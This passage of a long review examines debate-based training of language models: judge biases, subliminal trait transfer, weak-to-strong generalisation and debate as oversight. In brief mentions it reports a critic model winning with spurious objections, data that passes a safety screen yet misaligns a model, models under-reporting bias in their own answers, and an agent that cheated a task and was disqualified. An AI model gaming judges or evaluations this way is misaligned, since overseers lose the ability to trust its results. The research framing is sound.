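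On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, 38.7% of responses were unsafe when each model answered once. In debates where GPT-4o-mini also asked probing questions, the share was 21.0%, and fine-tuning on the lessons reduced it to 14.1%. The effect varied widely between models, with Llama's share falling from 15.8% to 4.6% and Phi's staying at 21.6%. All the figures after fine-tuning come from debates, so they don't measure how safe any of these models became when answering alone.

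### What do model judges reward?

A student can score higher because its answers are better, or because they have features that the judge favors, such as length. The full CoEvol method roughly tripled the average length of the random Alpaca answers, from 56 to 165 tokens. Nearly half of the advisor's suggestions were to add something, and the judge's criteria included the level of detail.

The later CoEvol runs show the same pattern. ChatGPT lengthened the average answer in the selected conversations from 282 to 335 tokens, and the student gained 3.5 points on AlpacaEval. Mixtral lengthened it to 465 tokens, and the student gained 9.7 points. Longer answers can deserve higher marks because they may explain more, but a test that rewards length can't separate better explanation from length alone.

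One of CoEvol's own examples shows how an error can pass for an improvement. Asked for the largest star in our galaxy, both the baseline student and the CoEvol student name VY Canis Majoris. The CoEvol student adds that if the Sun were a small grape, the star would be a basketball. CoEvol highlights this comparison as relevant extra information, but it is badly wrong. A basketball is only about 15 to 25 times as wide as a small grape, while the star is more than a thousand times as wide as the Sun.

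Judges may also favour text from related models. *The Fellowship of the LLMs* (Arif, Farid and colleagues, 2024) compared model judges with human labels on answers from Vicuna-13B and GPT-3.5. Relative to the human labels, Llama-3.1-8B strongly favoured Vicuna, GPT-4o moderately favoured it, and two Gemma models showed almost no bias. Vicuna is a fine-tuned Llama model, which may explain Llama's preference. The researchers attribute GPT-4o's preference to Vicuna's training on ChatGPT conversations, but that doesn't explain why GPT-4o would prefer Vicuna to GPT-3.5, which is also an OpenAI model.

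Cheng and colleagues found a related problem when they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-2 to look for bias in their own answers. Both models reported far fewer biased answers when told the text was their own than when told it came from a competing model.

Having the judges debate didn't reliably help. Arif and colleagues measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the debates, three copies of a model played a psychologist, a critic and a member of the public. The table gives the kappa for each test set.

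| Judge | FairEval | PandaLM-Eval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 0.327 | 0.688 | 0.410 |
| GPT-4o in debate | 0.404 | 0.654 | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 0.206 | 0.523 | 0.339 |
| Llama-3.1-8B in debate | 0.080 | 0.440 | 0.309 |

Debate improved results in only 7 of the 18 combinations of model and test, and four of those were on FairEval, which has 80 examples. The researchers chose a single GPT-4o judge because it was more consistent and cheaper.

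Their experiments on writing answers used a different procedure. One model wrote an answer, a reviewer suggested improvements, and the writer revised it. With Gemma-2-9B as the reviewer, Llama-3.1-8B's revised answers beat its unreviewed answers 71.8% of the time and GPT-4o's answers 49.0% of the time, up from 39.2% without review. When Llama reviewed its own work, its answers beat GPT-4o's 47.8% of the time, so a second model added little. GPT-4o judged all these comparisons, including the ones with its own answers. The researchers turned the results into preference data but left training a student on it to future work.

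A model judge can still be useful. Arif and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong judges such as GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Having the judge compare answers in both orders reduces the advantage of appearing first. But a judge can agree with people often and still consistently overvalue length, and training a student on thousands of its choices would reinforce that preference.

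The studies used human raters mostly to check the model judges:

| System | Main scorer | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| CoEvol | GPT-4 | None reported |
| DEBATunE | GPT-4 | 100 statements from each of two models |
| RLDF | BBQ answer key and GPT-3.5 | Five computer science students rated the answers |
| AIDSAFE | ShieldGemma, Claude 3 Sonnet and an exam answer key | None reported |
| RedDebate | LlamaGuard | Labels for some responses, to check the classifier |

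The RLDF raters found less bias when GPT-3.5 ran the debates than when each student debated with itself, so even the most direct human evidence favours using the stronger teacher.

### Does agreement remove shared faults?

Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate answers are faulty, and an answer enters the training set only if three agents approve it. If each agent misses a fault 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three miss it 0.8% of the time, and about one faulty answer gets through. If the agents are copies that miss the same faults, 20 get through, as many as with one reviewer.

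When agents share a preference, it is harder to detect than a shared factual error because there may be no false statement to point out. If three agents all think a padded answer is more helpful, further discussion is more likely to add padding than remove it. *CoEvol* warns that building every agent on the same model may let that model's biases accumulate. Asad and colleagues kept their safety classifier separate from the debaters because agents with the same flawed belief may be unable to correct each other.

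Stopping a debate once the agents agree can also discard useful data. Asad and colleagues tried ending each debate once all three agents had given safe answers, which removed about 46% of the responses. But some agents that began safely would have given unsafe answers in later rounds, and those failures had provided useful lessons. Without them, the share of unsafe responses rose from 16.0% to 17.8% in a version that stored lessons as text instead of fine-tuning on them.

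Some faults may not be visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that traits can spread between models with a common base through apparently unrelated data. Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model. Neither study tested debate data.

Cloud and colleagues called the effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how a student sometimes starts to favour cats after training on number sequences written by a teacher prompted to be obsessed with cats. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. If so, the risk would depend on how a developer trains the student as well as on the data. But *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in every task it tested, and presents a method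 for identifying and preventing it.

Rewording the text may not remove such a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) trained students on paraphrases written by a teacher that had been told to love a particular animal. The students' preference for that animal rose by up to 19 percentage points, even though the researchers had strictly filtered the paraphrases for accuracy. The preference rose even when the text contradicted it. A debate's summariser also rewords answers, so its summaries might carry traits in the same way.

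When the debaters are copies of the student, the student already has most of their traits. But many debates use prompts to give the agents temporary roles, such as a harsh critic or a 60-year-old gardener, and the teachers in the animal experiments also got their traits from prompts. Such a role might therefore affect the student even after a program has removed every mention of it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so testing a student only for the assigned role could miss part of the effect.

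## Can weaker models teach a student to surpass them?

Researchers have shown many times, without using debate, that weaker models can teach a stronger student to surpass them. It is much less clear whether a debate among the weaker models would help. In the closest experiments, either the stronger model debates or the weaker models teach without debating, and the weaker models first train on correct answers.

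What counts as surpassing the teachers depends on the student. A student that took part in the debate only has to outperform its own earlier version or the untrained team, and some students trained with MACA and *Debate, Train, Evolve* did both. A student smaller than the debaters can improve a great deal without coming close to their performance. A student more capable than the debaters could learn to give better answers than theirs, but if it copied their answers perfectly, it would end up no better than they are. People would be in the position of those weaker teachers if they had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

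### How a student can beat its own labels

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how a student model learns from a weaker teacher, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect teaching. The students almost always outperformed their teachers, an effect known as weak-to-strong generalisation.

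The usual measure of it is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score of the larger model trained on correct answers. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that does worse than its teacher has a negative PGR.

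PGR can mislead when the teacher changes. Suppose a debate raises the teachers' accuracy from 60% to 66% and the student's from 70% to 71%. The student has improved, but its PGR has dropped from 0.50 to 0.36. A fair comparison has to keep the original teacher's score in the formula.

On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. When predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

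Burns and colleagues' explanation is that a large model already knows a lot about a task before fine-tuning, so the labels mainly have to show it what the task is. Something similar probably happened when Gemma-7B got better at school maths by training on debates about medicine. If so, weak teachers can bring out a skill the student already has, but they can't supply knowledge that both they and the student lack.

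### Which mistakes does the student copy?

A student can often correct scattered mistakes in its labels, but it tends to learn systematic ones. If a teacher makes occasional, random arithmetic mistakes when labeling word problems, the correct method still explains more of the labels than any other simple rule, so the student is likely to learn it. But a teacher that always ignores spoiled goods gets the muffin problem wrong, along with every similar problem about broken eggs or rotten apples. The rule "ignore spoiled goods" fits all of those labels, so the student can learn it as easily as a correct rule.

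Theoretical work supports this distinction. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a framework in which the student surpasses its teacher because it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, find that a gain is more likely when the student approximates the teacher's average prediction. Averaging cancels errors in different directions but keeps those that are always in the same direction.

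Burns and colleagues' students did copy some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, although larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. The copying also got worse during training. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 0.15 to the PGR, but finding that moment requires knowing the correct answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites the same pattern in large distillation experiments, where adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage. A developer with weak debaters may therefore do better with a moderate number of debated answers than with as many as possible.

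One remedy, from Burns and colleagues, is to add a term to the loss that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's label. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. The added term helped little, or did harm, when teacher and student were close in size, as they are in most studies of debate.

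Debate among similar agents rarely corrects mistakes they all share. It mainly removes errors that only some of them make, which a strong student might have corrected anyway.

Suppose, as an extreme example with invented numbers, that a single model labels 100 problems and gets 60 right, 30 wrong through scattered slips and 10 wrong through a shared misconception. After a debate, only 10 slips remain, but the misconception affects 12 labels because two dissenting models adopted it. The labels improve from 60% to 78% correct. However, a student that corrects every slip but copies the misconception would score 90% after training on the single model's labels and 88% after training on the debated ones.

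Real students can't correct every labeling error, so they may still benefit from the cleaner labels. But more accurate labels don't always produce a better student, so *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proposes choosing weak supervisors by what the student inherits from them.

Debate can help more when the agents are different models, because one model's systematic mistakes may not be systematic in the others. But a vote among the models could also remove such mistakes.

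### When the stronger model does the debating

*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reports the most direct attempt to improve a weak supervisor through debate, but the debaters are the strong models. Two copies of Qwen-14B are each assigned a side and argue over three turns about whether a proposed answer is correct. Four copies of the smaller Qwen-7B then train on questions with known answers, reading the debate transcript along with each question. They label a second set of questions, and a Qwen-14B student trains on the average of their predictions.

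The control student learned from one Qwen-7B that had trained on the same correct answers without transcripts. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Both PGR columns use the score of the weak model without transcripts, so they are comparable.

| Test | Weak teacher | Student, no debate | Student, debate | Ceiling | PGR, no debate | PGR, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
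| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| CosmosQA (everyday reasoning) | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| AnthropicHH (preferred replies) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The improvements in PGR look large because the gaps between the weak teacher and the ceiling are small. Debate raised the students' accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points. On SciQ, the gap is 3.4 points, so one point of accuracy adds 0.29 to PGR. The AnthropicHH result means very little, because the ceiling model scored only 50.8% and guessing between two options would give about 50%.

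Most of the gain also disappears when only one weak model, rather than four, reads the debates. The student then scores 0.2 points above the control on three tests and the same as the control on AnthropicHH. Averaging four weak models that have all read the same debate adds at most another 0.2 points. The full gain requires four weak models that have each read a different debate, which suggests that varied arguments help. But the study doesn't report results for averaging four weak models trained without transcripts, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain an ordinary ensemble would have produced.

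The researchers also tried consultancy, in which a single strong model argues for an answer chosen at random. On SciQ the student scored 91.5%, the same as with no transcripts. The researchers acknowledge that consultancy is an easy method to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In a debate, the weak model also sees a reply to each misleading argument. However, accuracy fell steadily as debates grew longer than three turns.

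### Weak teachers that learn from their student

*MACPO* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested the direction that matters more here, from weak teachers (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B) to a strong student (Llama2-70B). The models learn from one another through repeated preference training. This isn't debate, because no model criticises another's answer or revises its own in reply.

The teachers first train on the replies that people preferred in half of a dataset about helpful or harmless behaviour. They then answer the questions in the other half, and the student trains on their answers. Each cycle of preference training then needs a good and a bad answer to every question. When the student is trained, the good answer is the teacher's answer that the student predicts best, and when the teachers are trained, it is the student's answer. Each model's bad answers come from a version of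 itself that Lyu and colleagues had trained on bad behaviour, again using human labels.

A separate reward model scored the results. The student averaged 49.4 across three tests after ordinary training on the teachers' answers and 49.1 with Burns and colleagues' confidence term. It averaged 59.5 after one cycle of MACPO and 67.9 after three. Human judges preferred the final student's replies to the confidence-term student's in 91% of comparisons on helpfulness, and in 69% and 90% on the two tests of harmlessness and safety.

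These gains are large, but they come from several changes at once. The ordinary student never learned from bad answers, which already had a clear advantage in MACA. When Lyu and colleagues took the student's bad answers from the weak teachers instead of from its own misbehaving copy, its scores dropped substantially. The comparison also has no 70-billion-parameter model trained on the human-preferred replies, so there is no ceiling from which to calculate PGR.

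The best evidence for using several teachers comes from the later cycles. With one teacher, the student began to get worse after the second cycle, while with three it kept improving through the third. When the student trained on its own good answers instead of the teachers', it declined from the second cycle onwards. Answers from different models, even weaker ones, seem to protect a student from the loss of variety that occurs in self-training. Debate might reduce this benefit, because it makes the teachers' answers more alike.

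Adding teachers isn't always enough. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the questions differ in kind from those the weak models know, ordinary training often leaves the strong student worse than its teachers. Their method, RAVEN, learns how much to rely on each weak model while the student trains, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on questions with known answers to predict which weak labels to trust, then trains the student only on the most trusted ones.

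Debate among weak teachers also needs to be compared with using a single weak teacher that writes out its reasoning. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2026) reports that students trained on reasoning from much weaker models recovered close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning, at a fraction of the cost. Other methods pass on only what the weak model learned. *Allspark* (2026) describes a method that adds a contrast between weak models' token scores to the strong student's own scores, then trains the student towards the result. A developer could try this with a small model improved through debate, hoping to pass on the improvement without the small model's mistakes.

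### Can a smaller student overtake its teachers?

Wang and colleagues report a case in which a student with 4 billion parameters beat one of its two teachers, which had 14 billion. In their method, MAD-OPD, the teachers debate a task and then assess the student's attempt token by token. Training needs no answer key. The table gives the scores of the trained student and both teachers in per cent. LiveCodeBench and MBPP+ test programming, and the other three benchmarks test the use of software tools.

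| Test | Student, untrained | Student, two teachers without debate | Student, debate | 8B teacher | 14B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 22.7 | 23.3 | 29.8 | 20.9 | 25.6 |
| MBPP+ | 60.3 | 60.6 | 66.4 | 63.6 | 75.1 |
| BFCL-v4 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 32.5 |
| τ²-Bench | 18.0 | 29.1 | 31.5 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| VitaBench | 14.6 | 17.7 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 21.7 |

The student overtook the larger teacher only on LiveCodeBench, which Wang and colleagues also used to choose the best saved version of each programming student. On MBPP+, which they did not use for that choice, the student was still almost nine points behind. It overtook the 8-billion-parameter teacher on four of the five tests, though it had started ahead of that teacher on LiveCodeBench.

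The comparison with teaching that used no debate is more convincing, because Wang and colleagues chose the saved model versions the same way for every method. Debate without the confidence weights raised the average on the two programming tests from 42.0% to 46.6%. On the tool-use tests, it made almost no difference (24.0% with debate, 24.1% without), and scores rose only when the confidence weights were added.

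On programming, the student reached 44.4% with the 14-billion-parameter teacher alone and scored lower with two teachers that didn't debate. The researchers' explanation is that two good programmers may solve a problem in incompatible ways, and averaging their advice token by token produces incoherent guidance. A debate lets the teachers settle on one approach before their advice is averaged. This benefit is largely separate from correcting mistakes, and it wouldn't carry over to a training set of finished answers, because each answer already follows a single approach.

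In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, the teachers are much stronger than the student. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro debate with the student, Mistral-7B, for up to four rounds. Models whose answers don't match an answer key reflect on their mistakes, and models with right answers explain how to fix them. Mistral then learns to imitate the correct responses and goes through preference training on pairs of right and wrong ones.

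The debate student's average over three science subjects and competition maths rose from 24.0% to 38.2%. Imitating Claude alone, without debate, raised it to 35.2%. The Claude student didn't receive preference training, so the fairest comparison is with the debate student's score without that training, which was 36.0%. Debate therefore added less than one percentage point at the imitation stage, even with three strong teachers and an answer key.

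The same debates also helped a stronger student less. Mistral's score on the maths problems rose from 8.0% to 17.3%, whereas that of Llama-3.1-8B, which had not taken part in the debates, rose from 45.8% to 48.0%. Neither student came close to surpassing its teachers. The method gives no reason to expect that a student would, since it depends on teachers that can explain the student's mistakes.

### Supervising models more capable than their supervisors

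Debate among weak supervisors looks like a poor safeguard for a much stronger model, because it tends to leave in the mistakes that a student copies most easily. Burns and colleagues warn that this problem may grow as students become more capable. Such models will probably represent human behaviour very well, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors are today. Today's strong students were also trained on a great deal of correct human work before fine-tuning. A model that knows things no person knows won't have seen people use that knowledge, so weak labels may be less able to bring it out.

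The alternative is to have the strong models expose one another's mistakes to a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests this with models close to the frontier. One strong model answers a coding or logic problem, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker model reads the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. In the control condition, the judge sees the same answers without a critic. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, summarise the result as an improvement only for judges above a certain level of ability. Pairings above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash.

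In those pairings the judge is only slightly weaker than the debaters. The experiments also measure how accurate the judge's verdicts are, not how well a student performs after training on them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for AI judges, which could be consistent with judges needing a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate.

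A judge is more likely to be exploited during training, because the model learns whatever earns a good verdict. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate helped keep the judge robust throughout reinforcement learning. It also describes an earlier experiment on maths problems with a weaker judge, in which answers became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A group of weak models acting as judge might catch more of these objections than one would, provided that the same objections don't fool them all.

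Anthropic has tried weak-to-strong training on one of its own large models, without debate. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher. On chat preferences, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, although they could check their PGR against the hidden correct labels as often as they liked. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) adds that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents hadn't designed it for.

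Several of the agents' methods use the student's own knowledge to judge the labels. One keeps the half of the examples whose labels best match those of questions the student represents similarly. This should remove scattered mistakes, but not a misconception that affects a whole group of similar questions. One agent cheated on the maths task by ignoring the weak teacher and always choosing the most common answer, and the researchers disqualified it.

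Wen and colleagues then tried a related method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system. The method estimates when the weak teacher is unreliable and, in those cases, relies more on the strong model's own judgments. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The strong model's preferences between replies were too slight to correct the labels, perhaps because the researchers had it choose between A and B without reasoning first.
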